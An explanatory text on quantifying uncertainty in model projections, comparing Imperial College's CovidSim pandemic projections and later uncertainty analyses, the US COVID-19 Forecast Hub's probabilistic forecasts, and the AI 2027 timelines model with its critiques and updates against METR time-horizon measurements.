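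The wording around a number also affects how readers respond to it. In the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, adding the word "estimated" or "around" had no detectable effect on how uncertain a figure seemed. A warning that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" made it seem more uncertain, but lowered trust and gave no indication of how far off the number might be. A fall in unemployment of "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" was clearer, and people trusted it about as much as the single number. In the same experiment, the equivalent "116,000 (±99,000)" reduced trust, though the corresponding format had no significant effect in the later test on migration.

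These formats show only the uncertainty that the modellers included in the calculation. For example, all twenty dots drawn from the exponential model assume unlimited growth. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* tested adding a separate statement of how confident the forecaster was. People played a version of the road-salting game with this statement and a dotplot of possible temperatures, and they used both in their decisions. The health department could do the same by publishing its dots for day 60 with a note that it has little confidence in the equation more than two weeks ahead. The note might make people trust the projection less, which would be appropriate in this case.

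## The CovidSim pandemic model, 2020 to 2021

On 16 March 2020, a week before Britain's first lockdown, epidemiologists at Imperial College London published projections of deaths from COVID-19 under different policies. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the epidemic. The projections came from a simulation model called CovidSim and were presented as single numbers and single lines on graphs. Within a year, another team had varied the model's inputs and measured some of the uncertainty that the projections left out.

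### What CovidSim simulates

The Imperial team adapted CovidSim from a program for pandemic influenza. It simulates individual people, whereas the outbreak formula calculates a total. Ferguson describes the program in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), written for the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic. The program divides the map into one-kilometre squares and fills them with a simulated population that matches the census. Each person belongs to a household and may also attend a school, university or workplace. People can infect others in these places or in the wider community, where they are more likely to meet those who live nearby.

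The team took its disease inputs mostly from early data. In the main runs, each infected person infects an average of 2.4 others at the start of the epidemic (R0 = 2.4), about 4.4% of infected people need hospital care, and 0.9% die. The team then adjusted how quickly infections arrived in the country until the model reproduced the number of deaths up to 14 March.

CovidSim represents a policy by changing who meets whom, whereas simpler models can only lower the overall contact rate. For case isolation, the team assumed that 70% of households comply, and that people with symptoms in those households cut their contacts outside the home by 75% for a week.

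### One number for each policy

Ferguson and colleagues compared two strategies. The first, mitigation, slows the epidemic without stopping it. The best version combined case isolation, household quarantine and social distancing for people over 70. In the model, it halved deaths to about 250,000, but peak demand for intensive care was still at least eight times what hospitals could provide.

Suppression aims to make case numbers fall. In the model, school closures and social distancing for everyone begin when new intensive care cases in one week exceed a threshold, and stop when weekly cases fall to a quarter of that threshold. The model projected 8,700 deaths over two years with R0 at 2.4, a threshold of 60, and case isolation and household quarantine in force throughout.

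The team explored some of the uncertainty by repeating the suppression runs with R0 from 2.0 to 2.6, which gave 5,600 to 12,000 deaths for the same policy. It also warned of "very large uncertainties" about transmission, the policies and people's behaviour. But the graphs had no uncertainty bands, and the report did not carry its 95% range for the share of infected people who die, 0.4% to 1.4%, through to the projected deaths. In an uncontrolled epidemic, deaths are roughly proportional to that share, so this range alone would widen the projection of 510,000 deaths to about 230,000 to 790,000.

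Without ranges, readers also couldn't tell whether a small difference in deaths came from the policy or from chance in the simulation. In one set of runs, lifting the measures earlier reduced deaths from 15,000 to 14,000, but in the similar runs with higher thresholds it increased them.

Ferguson says that CovidSim required too much computing to refit repeatedly to new data during the epidemic. The team built a faster model for that purpose, and by the end of 2020 was recalibrating it every week with Bayesian methods. Ferguson also distinguishes scenario modelling from forecasting. The report modelled scenarios, but these still needed uncertainty bands.

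### The report's part in British policy

Nguyen (2024) writes that epidemiological models were a major, perhaps the main, source of evidence for the British government's decision, and that this report was particularly relevant. The report reached SAGE, the government's emergency science advisers, through a group of epidemic modellers called SPI-M-O. Other universities also supplied models, so the report was not the only advice.

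Ferguson and colleagues called suppression "the only viable strategy at the current time". *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2023) explains that "viable" meant able to keep the health service from being overwhelmed, which had by then become the government's goal. The team had reached this conclusion only in the previous few days, partly because experience in Italy and Britain had doubled the estimate of the number of intensive care beds needed. A range that allowed for a twofold error in the earlier estimate would have shown this possibility sooner.

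Advisers also used a "reasonable worst case" for planning. On 25 March, SPI-M-O (2020) based it on Imperial projections with an R0 of 2.8, which was higher than any value in the report from nine days earlier. Ferguson thinks the label may already have contributed to the slow response by causing confusion, because SAGE had adopted Imperial's estimate of the death rate as its reasonable worst case, and people generally regard a worst case as unlikely. Advisers could have reduced the risk of confusion by saying how likely they thought such a high death rate was.

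### Sampling 19 of 940 inputs

Imperial released a rewritten version of the code in April 2020. In *CovidSim Report 9*, Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon provide files that let anyone reproduce the report's tables.

The release also let outsiders change the inputs. A team led by Wouter Edeling of CWI, a Dutch research institute, and Peter Coveney of University College London did this for a Royal Society pandemic initiative, according to CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions* (2020). The full results appeared in February 2021.

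Edeling's team counted 940 inputs. Many of them, such as settings for vaccines, had no effect on these simulations. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers chose 60 to explore, covering the disease, the control measures and the geography. They gave each a range based on data or expert opinion and treated every value within it as equally likely. They then used exploratory runs to reduce the list to 19.

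A grid with only three values for each of 19 inputs would need about 1.2 billion runs. The team instead used a method that adds runs where they are most useful. It starts with one value for every input, tries extra values, and compares the model's results with the predictions of a polynomial fitted to the earlier runs. It then samples more finely where the predictions are worst, so inputs that hardly matter need few runs. The method took 3,000 supercomputer runs for each of two scenarios.

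Both scenarios used all four measures: case isolation, household quarantine, social distancing and closure of schools and universities.

| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive care cases at which distancing and closures start | 60 | 400 |
| Weekly intensive care cases at which they stop | 15 | 300 |
| Average relative uncertainty of the inputs | 19.5% | 19.5% |
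| Average relative uncertainty of projected deaths | 61% | 39% |
| Amplification | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Share of variance due to three inputs | About 50% | About 67% |

The original projection for the stricter scenario was 8,700 deaths. The mean of the sampled runs was almost double that, and the original figure lay near the bottom of the middle 68% of results. A few runs gave five or six times the original figure, roughly 44,000 to 52,000 deaths. The original projection was therefore a poor central estimate even of the model's own results. World3's standard run was similarly a poor central estimate of that model's results for population.

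In the looser scenario, a single run with the original inputs reached 50,000 deaths about 600 days after 1 January 2020. Some of the sampled runs reached that number in under 200 days with the same policies.

The relative uncertainty in the table is the standard deviation divided by the mean. To calculate the amplification, the team divided the output's relative uncertainty, averaged over time, by the average relative uncertainty of the inputs. A threefold amplification is not unusual for an epidemic. In the outbreak example, a relative uncertainty of 20% in the growth rate leads to one of 180% in the number of cases on day 60, an amplification of nine. The measure also compares the combined effect of 19 uncertain inputs with the average uncertainty of a single input.

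In a Sobol analysis, the three most influential inputs were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before people with symptoms isolated, and how far social distancing reduced contacts. The first mattered mainly early in the epidemic. CWI points out that governments can influence the other two. Better data on those two would also have narrowed the range more than better data on travel between towns, for example, because the geographical inputs had little effect.

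### Why the real deaths did not fit the range

By early June 2020, Britain had recorded more than 40,000 deaths, far above the range for the stricter scenario. The looser scenario came closer, but its simulated epidemic still started too slowly, and its range did not capture the recorded deaths well.

The 3,000 runs varied only 19 inputs. Within each scenario, Edeling's team fixed R0, the start of the epidemic, the choice of measures and the model's equations. The team treated all of these except the equations as part of the scenario, although many modellers would call R0 a parameter and the start an initial condition. An error in any of these fixed items could shift the whole range of projections. For example, if cases double every four days, an epidemic that begins 12 days earlier is eight times as large on any given date in its early growth.

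R0 seems to have been especially important. In 2020 Ken Rice and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh reported that CovidSim would have forecast the deaths well with an R0 of about 3.5, far above the 2.0 to 2.6 in the original report. They already knew how many people had died, but their finding suggests that a wider range for R0 would have helped more than varying the other 19 parameters.

Part of the mismatch is not evidence against the model, because Britain never followed the simulated policy of switching measures on and off at fixed numbers of intensive care cases. Edeling's team tried estimating the thresholds from data to imitate what had happened, but this alone did not solve the problem.

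The equations may also have been a source of error. CovidSim did not include care homes until May 2020, although they were prominent in the first wave. Ferguson explains that epidemic models also usually assume people's behaviour stays constant unless a policy changes it. Changing the values of the 19 inputs could not correct such omissions.

If the Imperial team had published the range for the stricter scenario in March 2020, readers would have learned that its projection of 8,700 deaths was probably too low. They might also have trusted the upper end of the range too much. Edeling's team recommended using an emulator to calibrate the model against observed deaths, and repeating this for several scenarios, so that the range would account for more of the factors that had been held fixed.

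### The conclusion that did not need an exact count

Ferguson and colleagues' main conclusion, that governments would have to combine several measures, holds up well against the uncertainty that Edeling's team found. Under the best mitigation policy, projected demand for intensive care was at least eight times the supply. Even if patients had needed only a quarter as many beds as assumed, hospitals would have had at most half of what they needed. Even six times the projected deaths under strict suppression would be about 52,000, a tenth of the 510,000 projected for an uncontrolled epidemic.

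Comparisons between similar policies are less certain. Dropping household quarantine from the strict policy raised projected deaths from 8,700 to 12,000, a smaller change than sampling the inputs caused. Running the model for both policies with the same sampled inputs, as in the school closure example, would have shown whether quarantine made that difference.

Edeling's team acknowledged that the Imperial report never claimed to match the death counts of the following months. Coveney told the University of Amsterdam (2020) that the Imperial team "did the best job possible under the circumstances". Edeling and Crommelin write that their results are an argument for putting error bars on model projections, not an argument against modelling. Leaving out the error bars did not undermine the report's main advice, but it left officials unable to judge how far to rely on the individual numbers.

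### Ranges from many teams: the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

A laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, launched the Hub in April 2020. Research teams sent it weekly forecasts, mostly for the next four weeks. Anyone could soon compare the forecast ranges with the outcomes, which nobody could do with CovidSim's two-year scenarios.

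A team could submit a single number, but the Hub's combined forecast used only teams that gave a full set of quantiles. A forecast of deaths needed 23 quantiles, ranging from a number that deaths had a 1% chance of falling below to one they had a 99% chance of falling below. At first the Hub averaged the teams' values for each quantile. From late July 2020 it took the median instead, so that one team's implausibly high upper limit could not shift the result.

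A weakness of the Hub's method is that disagreement between models doesn't necessarily widen the combined range. Suppose three models give 95% ranges of 90 to 110 deaths, 140 to 160 and 190 to 210. The median of the lower ends is 140 and the median of the upper ends is 160, so the combined range is 140 to 160, no wider than any one model's. Pooling simulated outcomes from all three would give a range of roughly 90 to 210.

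The combined forecast of deaths still did well. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer and colleagues, 2022) checked forecasts for the 50 states from April 2020 to October 2021. The combined forecast's 95% ranges contained the actual number of deaths 90% of the time. For the 27 individual models, this figure ran from 31% to 93%, with a median of 78%. The Hub had obtained ranges from everyone, but most were too narrow.

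The forecasts also did worse than their average at important moments. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, the combined 95% ranges contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. The forecasts tended to be too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling. In Michigan and Louisiana, the ranges contained at least 95% of outcomes but were very wide.

Forecasts of cases were worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) examined 9.7 million of them in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. The share of reported case counts that fell within the 95% ranges dropped below 50% as cases grew in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the reported number of cases fell outside the 95% range in most places, even for forecasts made one week ahead.

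Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they come some weeks after reported cases, so a rise in cases gives warning. Case forecasters had no signal as clear. They also tended to assume that conditions would stay the same. Only three of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated allowed for changes in behaviour during the forecast period. The Hub had asked its death forecasters to allow for every possible change in conditions, but Cramer and colleagues report that most models depended on particular assumptions about policy, behaviour and the virus. Like the CovidSim study, these forecasts gave a range for one set of conditions.

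The Hub's baseline forecast simply assumed that cases would stay at last week's level, with a range based on past weekly changes. While cases were rising or falling, its central estimate was bound to be wrong, but it still scored better than most teams because its range was wider.

American flu forecasters later had similar trouble. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that in 2022–23, the combined 95% ranges for hospital admissions contained 86% of outcomes one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead.

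## The AI 2027 timelines model, 2025 to 2026

CovidSim's projections were first published as single numbers, and outsiders added ranges later. AI 2027, a forecast of when AI systems will take over software work and then AI research, sampled many of its inputs and published a range from the start. But it used the same value in every run for an input that largely determined the shape of the curve, and it was publicised with a single curve that the model had not produced.

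*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. A supplement by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic describes the timelines model, which estimates when a company will first have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that does a researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

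### From task lengths to a date

The organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the first results, from March 2025, showed that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

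The simpler of AI 2027's two methods extends this trend. It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and calculates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic put that threshold at 1.5 months of human work and Lifland at 10 years. The authors gave a probability of roughly 40% to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and about the same to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The authors also assumed that AI will increasingly speed up AI research, which makes the projected date earlier.

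The AI 2027 timelines model samples the doubling time, the threshold and other inputs from lognormal distributions. The logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows a bell curve, so the quantity is always positive and can lie far above its median. The doubling time has an 80% range of about 2.5 to 9 months.

The authors preferred their second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It estimates when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. It then extends the time horizon to a lower threshold and adds time for the abilities that a superhuman coder would still lack.

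### Why the curve becomes infinite

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model and its code. The model included no uncertainty in two important inputs. Every run started from a time horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR had published error bars for its measurements, and every superexponential run made each doubling exactly 10% shorter than the one before.

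The second of these inputs fixes a date on which the horizon becomes infinite. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next about 3.6, and so on. An endless series of such steps takes a limited time:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.6 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

If T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the shrinkage, the limit is T₀/α. The horizon after t months is:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

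H₀ is the starting horizon. With the model's central values, the horizon is 38 hours after two years and about five years of full-time work after three years. It becomes infinite around the start of 2029.

H₀ does not appear in the limit, so the curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the value of H₀. Suppose the best AI of 2025 could manage only tasks that take 15 nanoseconds. It would reach Jurkovic's threshold 13 years later than an AI that started at 15 minutes if every doubling took the same time, but only 15 months later if each doubling took less time than the one before.

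The table shows how much the date depends on the shrinkage. It leaves out the effect of AI on the speed of research.

| Shrinkage per doubling | Horizon becomes infinite | Reaches 1.5 months of work | Reaches 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 45 months | 73 months |
| 5% | 90 months | 36 months | 51 months |
| 10% | 45 months | 29 months | 37 months |
| 15% | 30 months | 24 months | 28 months |

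The fixed starting point matters much less. If the true horizon had been half or twice as long, the date when the superexponential curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold would shift by less than two months.

Because the authors sampled the doubling time, their runs became infinite on different dates. Across the doubling time's 80% range, the limit varies from 25 to 90 months. The published distribution was therefore wide, but it did not include uncertainty about the 10% figure. The authors later agreed that their choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary.

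Titotal also applied the assumption about faster research to past years. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made progress only 3 to 30% faster. In the second method, titotal found that the authors had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores but entered their own dates into the simulation instead of the curve's. The fitted curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027 for matching the best people. Lifland's range was September 2025 to January 2031.

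### Two curves through the same data

Titotal then fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 measurements. They matched the measurements about equally well but gave different projections, as the exponential and logistic curves did for the outbreak. One was superexponential, with each doubling taking 8.4% less time than the one before, and its projected time horizon became infinite before 2030. The other also sped up over time but never became infinite, and it projected a horizon of a few months in 2030.

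Titotal drew six curves, using different arguments for trusting or ignoring parts of the data. Some reached Jurkovic's threshold in 2026, and one never reached it. METR's simple seven-month trend reached Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. Titotal endorsed none of the six curves, and offered them to show how many different projections could fit the measurements.

As titotal acknowledged, the critique mostly uses curves drawn at the authors' central values, which differ from the median of the simulations because the median of a sum of several lognormal quantities is larger than the sum of their medians. This weakens the comparisons between the authors' central curves and past data. It does not affect the argument about infinity, which holds for any doubling time, or the comparison of the two fitted curves, which does not use the authors' values.

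### A graph from outside the model

The AI 2027 website illustrated the forecast with a graph of one rising line through METR's data, and Kokotajlo and Alexander shared versions of it. In the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. The first version of the graph put the latest AI, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out the two oldest AI models, which fitted the line less well.

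Lifland told titotal that the model's code had not produced the line, which was meant only to give a rough sense of the forecast. Lifland then plotted real runs of the model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story, and agreed that the line did not represent them.

By then, people were using the line to judge the forecast. Alexander and Kokotajlo had added new AI models to the graph and described them as weak evidence for the forecast, while others used the line as evidence against it. In August 2025, METR measured an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. A commenter on tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, read 4 hours from the line for the end of that year and called GPT-5's result strong evidence against the superexponential model. Showing a sample of the model's actual runs as thin lines on the graph would have prevented both sides from treating these comparisons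 as tests of the model.

### The authors' replies

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for finding the errors and promised to correct the graph, but they still disagreed with most of the critique. AI Futures Project's longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, argues that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that modelling and intuition together are better than intuition alone. It adds that nobody yet has the data to validate every part of such a model, and that leaving out important influences would be worse than estimating them by judgement.

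Their best argument is that an explicit model can be corrected. Within about two months, an outsider had found the fixed 10%, the unused curve fit and the misleading graph by reading a program of about 300 lines. Nobody could have checked an intuitive forecast this way. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that accepts much of the critique, makes a similar argument. Its author had separately examined the code and set the probability of superexponential growth to almost zero.

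The authors also pointed out that their results changed with the inputs. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, partly because of the modelling. The story kept 2027 because that was still the single most likely year, and rewriting the story would have taken too long. In a skewed distribution like this one, the most likely date comes before the median. A separate group of forecasters used the same model with their own inputs and got a median of 2032.

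In the discussion under *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, one of the authors said that the timelines model had received about 5% as much effort as the story. Reviewers had also focused on the story, and none had raised titotal's objections. But much of the public attention went to the forecast date.

### How uncertain the measurements are

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains how METR calculates a horizon and its interval. It fits a curve for the probability p that an AI completes a task of length t:

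p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The 50% horizon is h, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 1.2 hours.

METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing a random set of tasks and attempts from the originals and refitting the curve. The middle 95% of the results shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks METR happened to include. The effect is large because only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

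This range leaves out uncertainty about the shape of the curve. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and can double their 80% horizons. The range also leaves out uncertainty about task lengths. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for these errors might lower the longest horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

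ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation, which widened the intervals by 14%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, every horizon could shift by a factor of 2.3, which would change a projected date by only four or five months at recent growth rates. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

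A doubling of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress at different task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in the data could come from AIs passing through the 2-to-30-minute range, and a curve fitted to that range may not hold for longer tasks.

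### The forecast against the measurements

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The table applies different growth rates to the one-hour horizon, again leaving out any effect of AI on research.

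| Growth from 1 hour in March 2025 | November 2026 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 7 hours | 24 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 22 hours | 140 hours |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 48 hours | 3,500 hours |
| METR's measurement | 27 hours | |

AI 2027's central doubling time fitted the first year well and was a much better guide than the seven-month trend. Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time in 2025 at about 135 days, or 4.4 months, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. For early 2026, the central curves imply an 80% horizon of 70 to 80 minutes, and METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was a little over an hour. The publicised line, which had reached 4 hours by the end of 2025, was much too high.

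But the measurements cannot yet show whether the authors were right to include the superexponential curve. METR's intervals earlier in 2026 often extended a factor of two each way. An interval that wide around 27 hours would run from 14 to 54 hours and include both curves. The curves differ by a factor of two now and by a factor of 25 a year later, so a close match in 2026 is weak evidence for a date that depends on which curve continues. It also doesn't justify using a single value for the shrinkage, because the authors had no more evidence for 10% than for 5% or 15% when they chose it.

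Cotra's forecast shows how hard it is to judge a range before the forecast period ends. In January 2026 Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared weeks later, and by March Cotra thought those numbers were much too low and expected more than 100 hours. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to the original prediction, although the new tasks are harder than those Cotra had in mind.

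*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares AI 2027 with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the scenario's horizons were more than 110 times as long as the companies' figures. This gap is a serious objection to the model's later assumption that an AI with a certain horizon on METR's tasks can replace a company's programmers. It is not a fair test of the extrapolation itself, which projected results on METR's tasks, because those tasks are more clearly specified than most real work.

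### What the later models let vary

Lifland had already revised the model when the critique appeared. The new version drew the shrinkage from a distribution and allowed superexponential growth to begin later. Its two methods gave median arrival dates for superhuman coders of 2029 and 2030, about two years later than before, and a 25 to 40% chance of their arrival by the end of 2027.

At the end of 2025 the group published a new model. Its main milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time because of new measurements (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Lifland's median fell from 5.5 months to 4.5, and Kokotajlo's fell to 4. Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one, and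 his median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August the group addressed structural uncertainty more directly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version of the second, Kokotajlo assumed that AI already doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed would double every five months, and that an automated coder would require 20 times normal speed. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

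Each author then weighted the three methods and published a separate range for the arrival of an automated coder, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

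The three medians are about two years apart, but the upper ends differ by 40 years. A reader who saw only one author's distribution would miss that disagreement. The authors found it somewhat encouraging that the three methods gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent groups.

Less than three months later, new estimates suggested that the August model's ranges were too narrow on the fast side. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the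 most aggressive, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%. The result would be much less surprising if the true acceleration were near the bottom of METR's range.

The authors responded by keeping only the runs that matched the factor of 1.7, much as hydrologists discard parameter sets that don't fit a river's past flow. The remaining runs gave a median of February 2027 for an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and all the authors now expect this milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The February 2027 median depends on a small, extreme part of the original ensemble, where the results are most sensitive to the authors' chosen input distributions.
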